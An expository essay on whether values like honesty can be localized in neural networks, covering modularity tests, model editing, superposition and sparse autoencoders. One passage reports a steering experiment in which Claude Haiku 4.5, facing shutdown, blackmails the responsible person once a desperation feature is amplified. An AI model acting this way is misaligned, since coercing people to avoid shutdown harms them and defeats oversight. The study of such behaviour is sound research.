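Whether honesty is concentrated or spread out in a network also depends on what counts as a part. A researcher who checks neurons one at a time may find thousands that respond slightly to honesty, while another who looks for directions in the same activity may find a single direction for it, and both can be right. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) argues that networks don't divide naturally into neurons, attention heads or layers, because single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. Engineers chose those divisions when they designed the architecture, and nothing in training forces a function to stay within them.

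### Two quantities in two neurons

A toy network makes the point with simple arithmetic. It keeps track of two quantities, a and b, and has two neurons, which store them as

h₁ = (a + b)/√2

h₂ = (a − b)/√2

If a = 3 and b = 1, then h₁ is about 2.83 and h₂ about 1.41. Later layers recover a as (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b as (h₁ − h₂)/√2. If a researcher silences the first neuron by setting h₁ to zero, the later layers compute a = 1 and b = −1, which are both wrong. Silencing h₂ instead gives a = 2 and b = 2, which are also both wrong, so a and b are completely mixed at the level of individual neurons.

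Yet each quantity has its own direction, at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Changing a moves h₁ and h₂ up or down together, and changing b moves one up and the other down. If the researcher subtracts the part of the activity that lies along the direction for a, the two neurons go from (2.83, 1.41) to (0.71, −0.71), and the later layers receive a = 0 with b unchanged at 1.

Sometimes a rotation isn't enough. A second toy network stores h₁ = a + b and h₂ = b, so the same quantities, a = 3 and b = 1, give (4, 1). Later layers read a as h₁ − h₂. Setting h₂ to zero erases b but also changes the reading of a from 3 to 4. Setting h₁ to zero leaves b intact but changes the reading of a to −1. The directions for a and b meet at 45 degrees, and a rotation keeps the axes at right angles, so no rotation lets the researcher remove each quantity without changing the other. A map that also shears the space,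 z₁ = h₁ − h₂ and z₂ = h₂, gives (3, 1). The researcher can then set either number to zero and reverse the map, leaving the other quantity unchanged.

### Three levels of modularity

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, build a general test on this idea. They take the activity h(x) that an input x produces at some layer and multiply it by a matrix Q:

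z = Qh(x)

They then cut z into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder for everything else. There are three levels of modularity, which differ in what Q may do:

- At the unit level, Q may only reorder the neurons (a permutation). A and B separate at this level if they use different neurons.
- At the orthogonal level, Q may rotate the space, which preserves all lengths and angles (QᵀQ = I). The first toy network separates here.
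- At the linear level, Q may be any invertible matrix whose condition number stays below a set limit. The condition number is the ratio between the most and the least that Q stretches any direction, and the limit rules out maps that work by hugely magnifying tiny differences. The second toy network separates only at this level.

Each level includes the one before it, so functions that occupy separate neurons also count as separate at the other two levels.

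Saha and colleagues test whether A and B are separate using double dissociation, a method from the study of brain damage. If a patient can no longer recognise faces but still recognises objects, faces may just be harder, so that any damage affects them first. A second patient who recognises faces but not objects rules out that explanation. In a network, the researcher sets block A to zero, maps the activity back with Q⁻¹ and runs the rest of the network, then does the same with block B. The double-dissociation index is the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if the result is negative.

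One of their experiments uses small recurrent networks, which update the same set of neurons at every time step. The networks receive noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a cue indicates which of the two to report. The intact networks get 87.2% right on either task. Removing the motion block cuts accuracy on motion to 50.8% and on colour only to 83.6%. Removing the colour block cuts accuracy on colour to 55.8% and on motion only to 84.6%. The index is the smaller intended loss (31.4 points) minus the larger unintended loss (3.6 points), or about 0.28. This is a better result than it looks, because guessing gets half the answers right and so the index could hardly exceed 0.37 on this task.

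The more informative experiment trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 tasks at once, including two unrelated ones, pointing away from a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. The networks had the same size, tasks and learning procedure but differed in their nonlinear function. Some used softplus, which stays near zero for negative inputs and grows without limit for positive ones, and others used tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1.

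| Networks and tasks | Separate neurons | After a rotation | After a bounded linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, two unrelated tasks | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, two unrelated tasks | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

Earlier researchers looked at individual neurons in tanh networks like these and concluded that the networks lacked modular structure. They were right, or nearly right, at the level of neurons, since a search for the best division of the neurons raised the index only to 0.08. But the tasks were separable after a rotation, and more so after a linear map. The scores are best read as lower limits because the search for Q can miss good solutions. It evidently did for softplus, where the more flexible search scored slightly lower.

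The comparison between softplus and tanh matters most for the larger question. Both kinds of network had a uniform learning algorithm, but changing the activation function determined whether the tasks ended up in separate neurons. A developer therefore can't tell from uniform learning alone whether to search neurons or directions.

Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretrained models. In GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, they looked for one block that carries syntax and another that carries meaning. They retrieved each test sentence's nearest neighbours in both blocks. The syntax block should return sentences with the same grammatical template but different words, and the meaning block should return paraphrases. To score a block, they subtracted the other block's accuracy on the same task from its own, then divided by its own. When Q could only sort neurons, both scores were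 0. With a rotation, they rose to 0.85 for syntax and 0.48 for meaning, and with a linear map, to 0.95 and 0.79.

They did the same for the content and style of images, using photographs repainted in the style of various paintings. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, neighbours in the style block shared the query's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content block. When the search could only sort neurons, the ratio was 1.1. ResNets, an older family of vision networks, were an exception, with content and style separating poorly at every level.

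These results are weaker than the recurrent ones because they rest mainly on retrieval. Retrieval shows that the model's activity holds the two kinds of information in separable form. It doesn't show that removing the syntax block while the model is writing would make it lose its grammar but still handle meaning. Saha and colleagues propose behavioural tests of this kind as a next step.

The distinction between levels may also affect how we interpret brain research. Brain scans of the human language regions have not reliably separated syntax from meaning in individual voxels, the small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures. Syntax and meaning might still occupy separate subspaces, but finding such subspaces in a model wouldn't show that the brain has them.

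### Can a flexible search find separation anywhere?

If a search for a function can transform the network's activity in any way, it will always succeed, so its success is no evidence that the network computes that function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a strong version of this for a common method. Researchers propose an algorithm, look for a map from the network's activity to the algorithm's variables, and then change those variables to see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the map can be any nonlinear function, then under fairly mild assumptions every network matches every algorithm. Roughly, as long as different inputs produce different activity, a flexible enough map can recover the input from the activity and compute the variables itself.

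In one experiment, a complex map matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence. The match was 100% accurate, even though the models couldn't do any task. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. The complexity of the map is therefore evidence about how a network organises information, and a report of separate subspaces means little unless it includes that complexity.

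Saha and colleagues used only linear maps with a limit on stretching, and they tested whether even these were too flexible. In the motion and colour networks, their learned maps scored about 0.26 in this comparison. Random maps with the same amounts of stretching scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. Shuffling the content and style labels for Swin-Base also reduced its scores to about chance. These controls make it unlikely that the search created the separation. Some caution about the vision results is still reasonable, because a few maps in a sweep of block sizes stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another.

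The method also fails to separate tasks that should not be separable. Saha and colleagues tried it on a task that involves comparing two stimuli and on the same task with a delay between the stimuli, which requires everything the first task does plus memory. Even with the most favourable settings, the index was no higher than 0.05 in softplus networks and was zero in tanh networks.

Honesty may well depend on knowledge in the same way. The car dealer's sales assistant can't honestly report the accident unless it can read the service record and understand what an accident is. Removing that understanding would also stop it from telling the truth, however localized its disposition to be honest was. A developer should therefore expect a one-way result at best, where an intervention might change whether the assistant lies without changing what it knows, but not the reverse. A double dissociation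 is a fairer test for functions that don't depend on each other, such as honesty and politeness.

### Reading, disrupting and editing

Finding where a network carries some information is different from finding what the network depends on, and neither necessarily shows the best place to make a lasting change. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues used a standard neuroscience method to find one axis that tracked the strength of the motion and another that tracked the colour. Each axis accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in its quantity. Yet removing either one lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, because the networks relied on subspaces of about 15 dimensions. Similarly, a probe could accurately detect the sales assistant's lies, but removing the direction it reads might do little to stop them.

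*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made the gap between disrupting and editing widely known. It studied 652 facts in GPT-J, an early open language model with 6 billion weights, and used causal tracing to locate them. A prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" normally makes the model answer "Seattle". The researcher adds noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" very unlikely, then restores the original activity at a few layers and measures how much of the probability returns. The layers that restore the most supposedly carry the fact. Hase and colleagues then tried editing various layers with a method called ROME to make the model give a false answer.

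Edits did not work best at the layers that tracing picked out, as they should have if location mattered. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result explained another 0.1%. Results were similar for erasing facts and for strengthening them, and across several editing methods. Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing and editing are ways of answering different questions. Information builds up in the residual stream over many layers, and an edit in one layer can apparently override information from others. Because ROME succeeded almost fully at nearly every layer, its success at any one layer is hardly evidence that the fact is stored there.

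Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem when they studied truthfulness, which is closer to a value. They tested Alpaca-7B, a small model with 1,024 attention heads, on questions that invite common misconceptions. They used probes to choose the 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a difference-in-means direction at those heads made the model more truthful, while doing so at random heads mostly didn't. Many researchers would have concluded from this result that they had located truthfulness.

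Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit at each set of heads. Editing the 16 chosen heads now worked about as well as retraining across all the layers, but so did editing many sets of 16 random heads. They also edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. Five of these edits worked about as well as full retraining, and none of those five heads had scored highly on the probe. The first comparison was misleading because the simple steering method suited the chosen heads but not the random ones. The study covers only one old model and one set of questions, but a single counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit doesn't establish where a function is located. The developer of the sales assistant might stop it from lying by adjusting an arbitrary head, which would be useful, but still not know what had produced the lie.

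Later work has partly restored the link between location and editing by testing how well edits hold up. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of choosing which components to retrain when changing facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. Methods that trace effects on the output often did no better than retraining everything. Guo and colleagues also tried retraining the feed-forward layers that look up the athlete's sport and add it to the residual stream, before other components turn it into an answer. These edits held up better when the question became multiple choice, and the models were slower to recover the old facts when retrained on some of them. Output tracing probably does worse because it tends to find the components that extract and format an answer. Changing those leaves the fact in place, so a differently worded question can still retrieve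 it.

It is hard to judge such methods when nobody knows the true location. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by training facts into weights they had chosen in advance. They took profiles of fictional people, with email addresses and phone numbers, from an existing dataset, and trained models of 1 billion and 7 billion weights so that the profiles of each group of people could change only that group's own randomly scattered 5% of the eligible weights. They then used current unlearning methods to erase some of the people and scored whether each method had altered the right weights, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515 and a method given the true location scored 0.915, although the first suppressed the addresses almost as well as the second.

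The methods differed once Boglioni and colleagues trained the models on other personal data and tried to extract the erased addresses. The method that was given the location leaked least. For phone and licence numbers, though, the best ordinary method held up equally well, so knowing the location isn't always necessary. The planted facts are also a favourable case, since ordinary training doesn't confine a fact to 5% of the weights. These results suggest that location can matter a great deal for permanent removal, and that existing methods are bad at finding it.

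A correct location can also go out of date. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked which components two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, relied on for various tasks during further training. The set of important components changed substantially, even for tasks the models had already mastered, and it changed much more in attention than in feed-forward blocks. If a developer finds the components behind the sales assistant's lies and retrains only those, that restriction may prevent a change that would otherwise have occurred in other components.

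*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that reading what an attention head contributes is easier than installing new behaviour in it. A head writes an average over the positions it attends to, so a change to the content it passes along is diluted. Installing a behaviour worked when the edit also changed the query and key, which determine where the head attends.

Because of superposition, even a part whose location is known may have other functions. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, distinguish localization, which is where knowledge is, from entanglement, which is how much structure it shares with other knowledge. They trained six small models that separated biology from other topics to different degrees, then made each one forget biology. With two unlearning methods, the least entangled models lost only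 about a quarter as much other knowledge as the most entangled one for the same amount of forgetting. With a third method, the advantage was small and uncertain. The training may have changed more than entanglement, but entanglement is the most likely cause because the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout.

### Tests for a localized value

Anyone who claims to have localized a value should first specify whether they mean a concept, a signal or a disposition, and whether they found it in neurons, in a subspace after a rotation, or in a subspace after a more flexible map. If they claim an edit has permanently removed a disposition, someone should also try to bring it back with new prompts and further training. The evidence above also suggests four more tests.

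1. The location should work in domains that the researchers didn't use to find it. If they found it in conversations about cars, changing it should also affect whether the model lies about a medical result or a failed software test. Otherwise they may have found pushy sales talk, or something specific to cars.

2. It should beat matched controls. These include random sets of the same number of heads, neurons or dimensions, and the researchers have to put as much effort into finding a good edit for the controls as for their own candidate. They should also repeat the search with shuffled labels. If shuffled labels produce an equally good "honesty subspace", the search was too flexible.

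3. Changing it should spare other functions. The sales assistant should still read the service record correctly, explain what honesty is, write grammatical sentences and portray a liar in a story. Where two functions don't depend on each other, researchers should also damage the second and check that the first survives.

4. The result should replicate in models trained from other random starting weights, and after further training of the same model. The particular neurons will probably differ. What should recur is that the same search finds a part of similar size, at the same level of description, with similar effects on behaviour.

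## Superposition and feature reuse: the case that values are hard to localize

A search for honesty will fail those tests if no part of the network carries honesty and little else. The argument that no such part exists has three premises:

1. One learning rule trains the same weights on every subject.
2. This kind of training packs many features into shared dimensions and reuses features across tasks.
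3. Values bear on every subject.

If all three hold, any attempt to change honesty will damage something else.

Ordinary transformers train the same weights on every subject. People often mention superposition and feature reuse together, but the two have different consequences. Superposition stores unrelated features in the same dimensions, so changing one can disturb another. In feature reuse, the model uses a single feature in many tasks. A developer may then have only one feature to find, but changing it will affect all those tasks.

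### Why networks store more features than they have dimensions

This packing is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied in networks small enough to inspect completely. Such a network receives a list of feature values x, compresses it into a shorter list h = Wx, and tries to rebuild the original:

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h points in each of these directions, the bias b shifts the results, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the squared error, with more weight on important features. The features are sparse, meaning most are zero on any given input. Language is similar, since most of the concepts a model represents don't come up in any given sentence.

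The simplest case has two features and only one number to store them in. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze it in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* for features that are either 0 or 1, each active with probability p. If the network stores only the first feature, it makes an error whenever the second is active, so its expected error is p. It can instead store the difference, h = f₁ − f₂, and read the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both readings are right unless the two features are active together, when they cancel and the network misses both, so the expected error is 2p². For features that are active 1% of the time, the expected error is 0.01 if the network ignores one feature and 0.0002 if it stores the difference.

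In this example, the ReLU readings become almost perfect as the two features become rarer, but a linear probe on h can still explain only half of the variation in either feature. A network may therefore represent honesty even if a linear probe fails to find it.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were frequently active, the network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When the five features were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, the network represented all of them, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

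Features A, B, C, D and E sit in order around the pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. The others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. If only A is active, with a value of 1, the readings are 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. A bias of −0.31 lowers the readings for B and E to zero, and ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. Only A is left, at 0.69. The trained network's directions are slightly longer, which compensates for A's drop from 1.

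The method fails when A and C are active together. Each then has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the bias reduces to zero. B lies between them and picks up 0.31 from each, so the output shows B, which is absent, instead of A and C. This error adds little to the training loss because any particular pair of features is active together on only 0.25% of inputs.

If a researcher correctly identifies the direction for A and removes it from the network's activity, B's reading falls from 1 to 0.90 when B is active, and C's falls to 0.35 when C is active. The final outputs, after the bias and ReLU, are as follows (rounded, with directions of length 1).

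| Situation | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A active | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C active | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B active, direction of A removed | 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| C active, direction of A removed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

In the last case, C has almost vanished and the network identifies it as B. If A stood for lying and C for an accident in the service record, removing the direction for lying would leave the sales assistant nearly unable to detect accidents, which is the collateral damage the argument predicts.

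The pentagon exaggerates the damage, though, because it has only two dimensions. Shi and colleagues show that for d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps summed over every ordered pair come to at least d(d − m)/m, an average of (d − m)/m per feature. Removing a direction lowers another feature's own reading by the square of their overlap, so this average also measures the total damage from removing one direction. In the pentagon it is 1.5, shared among four features. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and ten times as many features, packed as evenly as possible, it is 9, shared among about 41,000 features, so each loses 0.02% of its reading on average. Superposition alone is therefore a weak reason to expect that removing one direction from a large model will do much harm.

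The damage could be worse if a value takes up many directions, or if other features have directions close to its own. Features that tend to occur together are likely to cause trouble. In Elhage and colleagues' networks, training gave such features directions at right angles when there was room, placed them side by side when there wasn't, and merged them into one direction when there was even less. Suppose the sales assistant's training data nearly always combined lying with a pushy tone. The network might then have a single direction for both, and no analysis of its activity could separate them, because the network would no longer represent the difference.

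Networks can also compute with packed features. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to calculate the absolute values of 100 sparse features. Without sharing, each feature would take two neurons, so the network could handle only 20, but gradient descent found useful approximations for more than that. This is relevant to values because a disposition to tell the truth has to be computed from the situation as well as stored. But computing seems to need more room than storing. For certain families of yes-or-no tasks, Shi and colleagues report that the width needed to store the answers grows only with the logarithm of their number, while a network that computes them all needs far more. A network may therefore be less able to pack dispositions than concepts, though these proofs concern artificial logical tasks.

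### Which values would share dimensions?

In the toy networks, a feature has one of three fates: the network ignores it, stores it in shared dimensions or gives it a dimension of its own. Importance and frequency decide which. In the two-feature example, let an error on the first feature cost I₁ and an error on the second cost a smaller amount, I₂. Dropping the second then costs pI₂, and sharing costs p²(I₁ + I₂), so sharing pays only when

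p < I₂ / (I₁ + I₂)

If the first feature is 99 times as important as the second, they should share a dimension only if each is active less than 1% of the time. Otherwise the first should have the dimension to itself. Similarly, making one feature in the pentagon more common pushes the other features' directions away from it.

The prediction for a value depends on how general it is. Honesty matters in nearly every reply an assistant gives, and developers penalize falsehoods in post-training. A general honesty feature would therefore be both common and important, so the theory predicts that it gets its own dimension. A rule against hiding flood damage from car buyers would matter in very few conversations, so it would probably share dimensions with thousands of other rare features. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* uses similar reasoning to predict that signals of expected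 reward occupy only a few neurons.

It is hard to say which description fits a real model's honesty. In the toy model, a feature is important if getting it wrong adds a lot to the training loss, and in pretraining only a small share of tokens depend on whether someone is lying. Honesty might therefore start out packed in with other features and become important only in post-training, when the network already has most of its structure. A wider network wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Shi and colleagues describe how random starting weights can put several features on the same neuron even when there is room for each to have its own, and how some kinds of training leave them there.

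### Feature reuse across languages and tasks

Good evidence of feature reuse comes from how a model handles different languages. In a 2025 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers traced which features influenced which others as Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the parts of the mechanism they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages.

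The researchers tested this by suppressing the features for "opposite" and putting in features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model then produced a suitable synonym in each language. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" also worked in all three. However, the synonym features had to be about four times as strong as normal to take effect, and only 10 of the 27 multilingual features were among the most influential in every language. The three languages share much of the mechanism, but the influence of each part varies by language.

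To test whether this was general, the researchers compared the features active on a paragraph with those active on its translations. Sharing was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were more specific to each language. The overlap also grew with scale. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the proportion of shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku was more than twice that in a smaller model.

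*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) examined why models share representations across languages by retraining them on different mixtures of languages. Shared representations appeared even when no language dominated the data, which suggests that they don't depend on the model translating everything into English. This fits the view that a uniform learner tends to reuse what it has learned. In the same study, changing a small set of features in the final layers was enough to change the output language.

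That result counts against the argument that because values bear on every subject, no separate part of the model holds them. The choice of language affects nearly every word a model writes, on any subject, yet a small set of features can control it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also has an arithmetic feature that responds when it adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The feature is active in plain sums, tables of costs, astronomical measurements and academic citations. In one citation, the model worked out the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

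If honesty works like this, a correction the developer makes for car sales should carry over to medicine and software. But a feature for "this statement contradicts the record" would be useful for proofreading, writing detective stories and lying convincingly as well as for telling the truth. The disposition to be honest may consist largely of connections between such general-purpose features. Removing one of these features would then change many other abilities along with honesty, even if researchers had located the feature correctly.

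So reuse makes a function easier to find but harder to change in isolation, as Wybitul and colleagues' experiments on forgetting biology also suggest.

### Fractured and entangled representations

Reuse may be less common than these examples suggest. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that conventional training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A concept is fractured if the network uses separate mechanisms for it in different contexts. The mechanisms are entangled if changing one also changes things that should be independent of it. A value represented this way would be about as hard to localize as possible. The developer could correct the mechanism for lying about cars and still have a model that lied about medicines, and the correction might also make its grammar worse.

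The main evidence is a comparison of two networks that draw the same skull. The first comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which of 15 candidates would be the parents of the next generation. A small network generated each image by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour. Visitors had no fixed target, and one line of descent happened to reach a skull. Kumar and colleagues made the second network by taking the first one's architecture, giving it new random weights and training it by gradient descent to draw the same skull.

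The two images look identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network builds the two halves from a patchwork of unrelated patterns that become symmetric only at the last layer, and changing its weights distorts the picture. A rotation revealed tidier features in the tanh networks in Saha and colleagues' experiments, but Kumar and colleagues still found disorder in the trained network when they tried other axes and when they moved the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on any choice of axes.

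Gradient descent may not be the cause. In earlier work, networks evolved to match fixed Picbreeder images also became bloated. Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning may matter more. The original Picbreeder network's ancestors produced symmetric images before they produced faces, so later features could build on that symmetry. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it might develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before it has a general method to reuse.

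The evidence from language models is much weaker. GPT-3 (2020) counted pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when it was about chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that better answers don't prove better internal organization, because the trained network's skull image is perfect too. That is fair, but it means that behaviour alone can neither refute the hypothesis nor establish it.

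Kumar and colleagues also point to Claude's addition. For 36 + 59, one pathway estimates the rough size of the answer, another works out the last digit, and later features combine the two. This isn't the schoolbook method, and it is inelegant, but it isn't fractured in the sense that matters here, because features from it also appear in the citation example. At least for addition, a large model seems to reuse a patchwork method widely.

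The skull example may also be a poor guide to language models because the network learned only one image. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might lead a network to represent symmetry once, or might only add more fragments, but they leave the question to future experiments. Training exposes a language model to honesty in a vast range of settings. This should favour a shared mechanism where examples are plentiful and separate mechanisms in unusual situations, where a developer is less likely to notice them.

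### Can sparse autoencoders undo the packing?

If networks store features as overlapping directions, researchers might be able to use a sparse autoencoder to recover those directions and avoid the collateral damage. The autoencoder approximates a state h as b + Dz, where D is a dictionary whose columns are the directions and z lists how strongly each one is active. Given enough examples from the pentagon network, it should find the five directions that are mixed together in the two neurons.

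It also allows a more precise edit. The formula in Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, is

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where z′ is the edited list. In the pentagon, this subtracts the contribution of A only when A is active. When C is active alone, the entry for A is zero, so the edit changes nothing and C keeps its full reading instead of falling to 0.35. The formula also preserves whatever part of h the autoencoder failed to rebuild. If the dictionary were correct, this would be a good answer to the argument from packing.

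But a dictionary may divide concepts differently from the model. A larger dictionary often splits one feature into several, so a single direction for dishonesty might become separate ones for deceptive sales talk, excuses and forged documents. A specialized direction can also absorb part of a more general one. When a car dealer lies, the dishonesty direction might then stay at zero because the one for deceptive sales talk already covers the case, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the model wasn't representing dishonesty. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) lists two standing objections to the method: features split or merge as the settings change, and the dictionary doesn't fully reconstruct the model's activity. The size of the dictionary can therefore affect how localized honesty appears. And if part of honesty lies in the activity that the dictionary fails to reconstruct,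 editing the dictionary's features will miss that part.

An autoencoder can reconstruct its data well without finding the right directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested four designs on synthetic data with known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. In real models, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. Results on synthetic data vary a lot with the settings, however. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which one design recovered 98.4% of the features when it could use 20 directions at a time, but 23.4% when it could use 50. For a real model, nobody has a list of the true features to check the settings against. *Toward Identifiable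 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also notes that researchers don't understand well whether sparse autoencoders have a unique solution.

Sparse autoencoders have also done badly in practical comparisons. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested them on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the detectors' training data. Autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also need much less compute, and the team deprioritized fundamental work on them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, similarly found that simple methods could match autoencoders on tasks such as finding spurious correlations. On a test of controlling a model's output language, Lamsiyah and colleagues report a score of 84.5 for a plain difference-in-means direction and 42.3 for one built from autoencoder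 features, though the two methods acted on different layers.

These comparisons mostly concern properties that researchers had named in advance. If a developer already has examples of honest and dishonest replies, a probe or a difference-in-means direction is probably the better starting point. An autoencoder is more useful for exploring a model without knowing what to look for. Leading groups have taken different paths on this kind of exploration. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a general shift from reverse-engineering whole networks to methods that measurably help with safety problems. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the change in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

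Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders to investigate misbehaviour. The June edition of its *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them valuable for this, but says that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or other irrelevant details. One remedy is to average the model's activity over a whole turn of conversation and train the autoencoder on the averages. In a test on a 7-billion-weight model, an AI judge preferred the resulting features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time, although they were worse at distinguishing between turns.

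Explaining a model's behaviour in general is harder than explaining it in a single conversation. Superposition affects the connections between features as well as the features themselves, so two unrelated features can appear connected only because their directions overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider these false connections a central obstacle to analysing whole networks. To map everything that influences the sales assistant's honesty, researchers would have to separate the false connections from the real ones.

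Even a correctly labelled feature may not be the one that influences behaviour. The May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. Researchers strengthened them one at a time in a test where the model learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to blackmail the person responsible, which it normally refuses to do. Only one feature made it blackmail the person. That feature was connected to others about acting on desperation, while the rest were connected to features about discussing it. This resembles the difference between a disposition and a value concept, although, as with any steering result, the feature may not drive the behaviour in ordinary use.

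The researchers then asked another Claude model to predict which feature in each of ten groups of similar-looking features would change the studied model's behaviour. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given the texts that activated each feature most strongly. Its score improved to 0.355 with information about which later features each one influenced and which words it promoted. A developer who finds several plausible features for honesty still has to test them one by one.

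## Emergent modules: the case that values could separate out

Sharing neurons between tasks can cause problems for the network as well as for the researcher. Training that improves a model's arithmetic changes weights that its grammar may also depend on, and the grammar can get worse, which researchers call interference. Using separate neurons for arithmetic and grammar would prevent this, so a uniform learner might form modules without anyone designing them. A module is a part that researchers can disrupt with a large effect on one function and little effect on others. Honesty might also form a module, and the developer of the car dealer's sales assistant could then correct it without damaging the rest of the model.

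The size of the interference follows from the update rule. Suppose training takes one small step to reduce the loss on task A, whose gradient is g_A. If g_B is the gradient for task B at the same weights, then

change in loss on B ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. When it is negative, learning A makes the model worse at B. When A and B depend on entirely different weights, every term is zero, so learning one does not affect the other.

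But the terms can also cancel when both tasks use all the same weights, so a network can avoid interference without giving each task its own neurons. The tanh networks that Saha and colleagues studied, whose tasks separated only as subspaces, may be an example. When the dot product is positive, learning A improves B, and separating the tasks would lose that benefit. The argument therefore predicts separation only for tasks that pull the weights in conflicting directions. Honesty may well involve such a conflict, since the same model has to write convincing fictional swindlers and answer customers truthfully.

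Some smaller networks have developed specialized parts during training. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019), in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, trained single recurrent networks on 20 tasks and found that under certain conditions the units formed clusters, with some units active only during particular tasks. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) used masks to identify the weights behind a function, and their work also suggests that modules sometimes form on their own. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, found that image networks trained on both faces and objects split into two systems, while other visual categories separated to varying degrees. According to *An optimized solution for face recognition*, from MIT News, the early stages used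 general visual processing and only the final stages were specific to faces.

### Forty-six tasks in six language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looked for modules in six open-weight models with 24 to 123 billion weights. It used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists have linked each domain to a different network in the human brain, but researchers haven't yet checked many of these tasks against brain activity.

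Each task consists of pairs of prompts with a small difference that changes the right answer. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Pengrui Han and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate how much each hidden unit in the feed-forward blocks affects the answer. For each task they kept the top 0.1% of units, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

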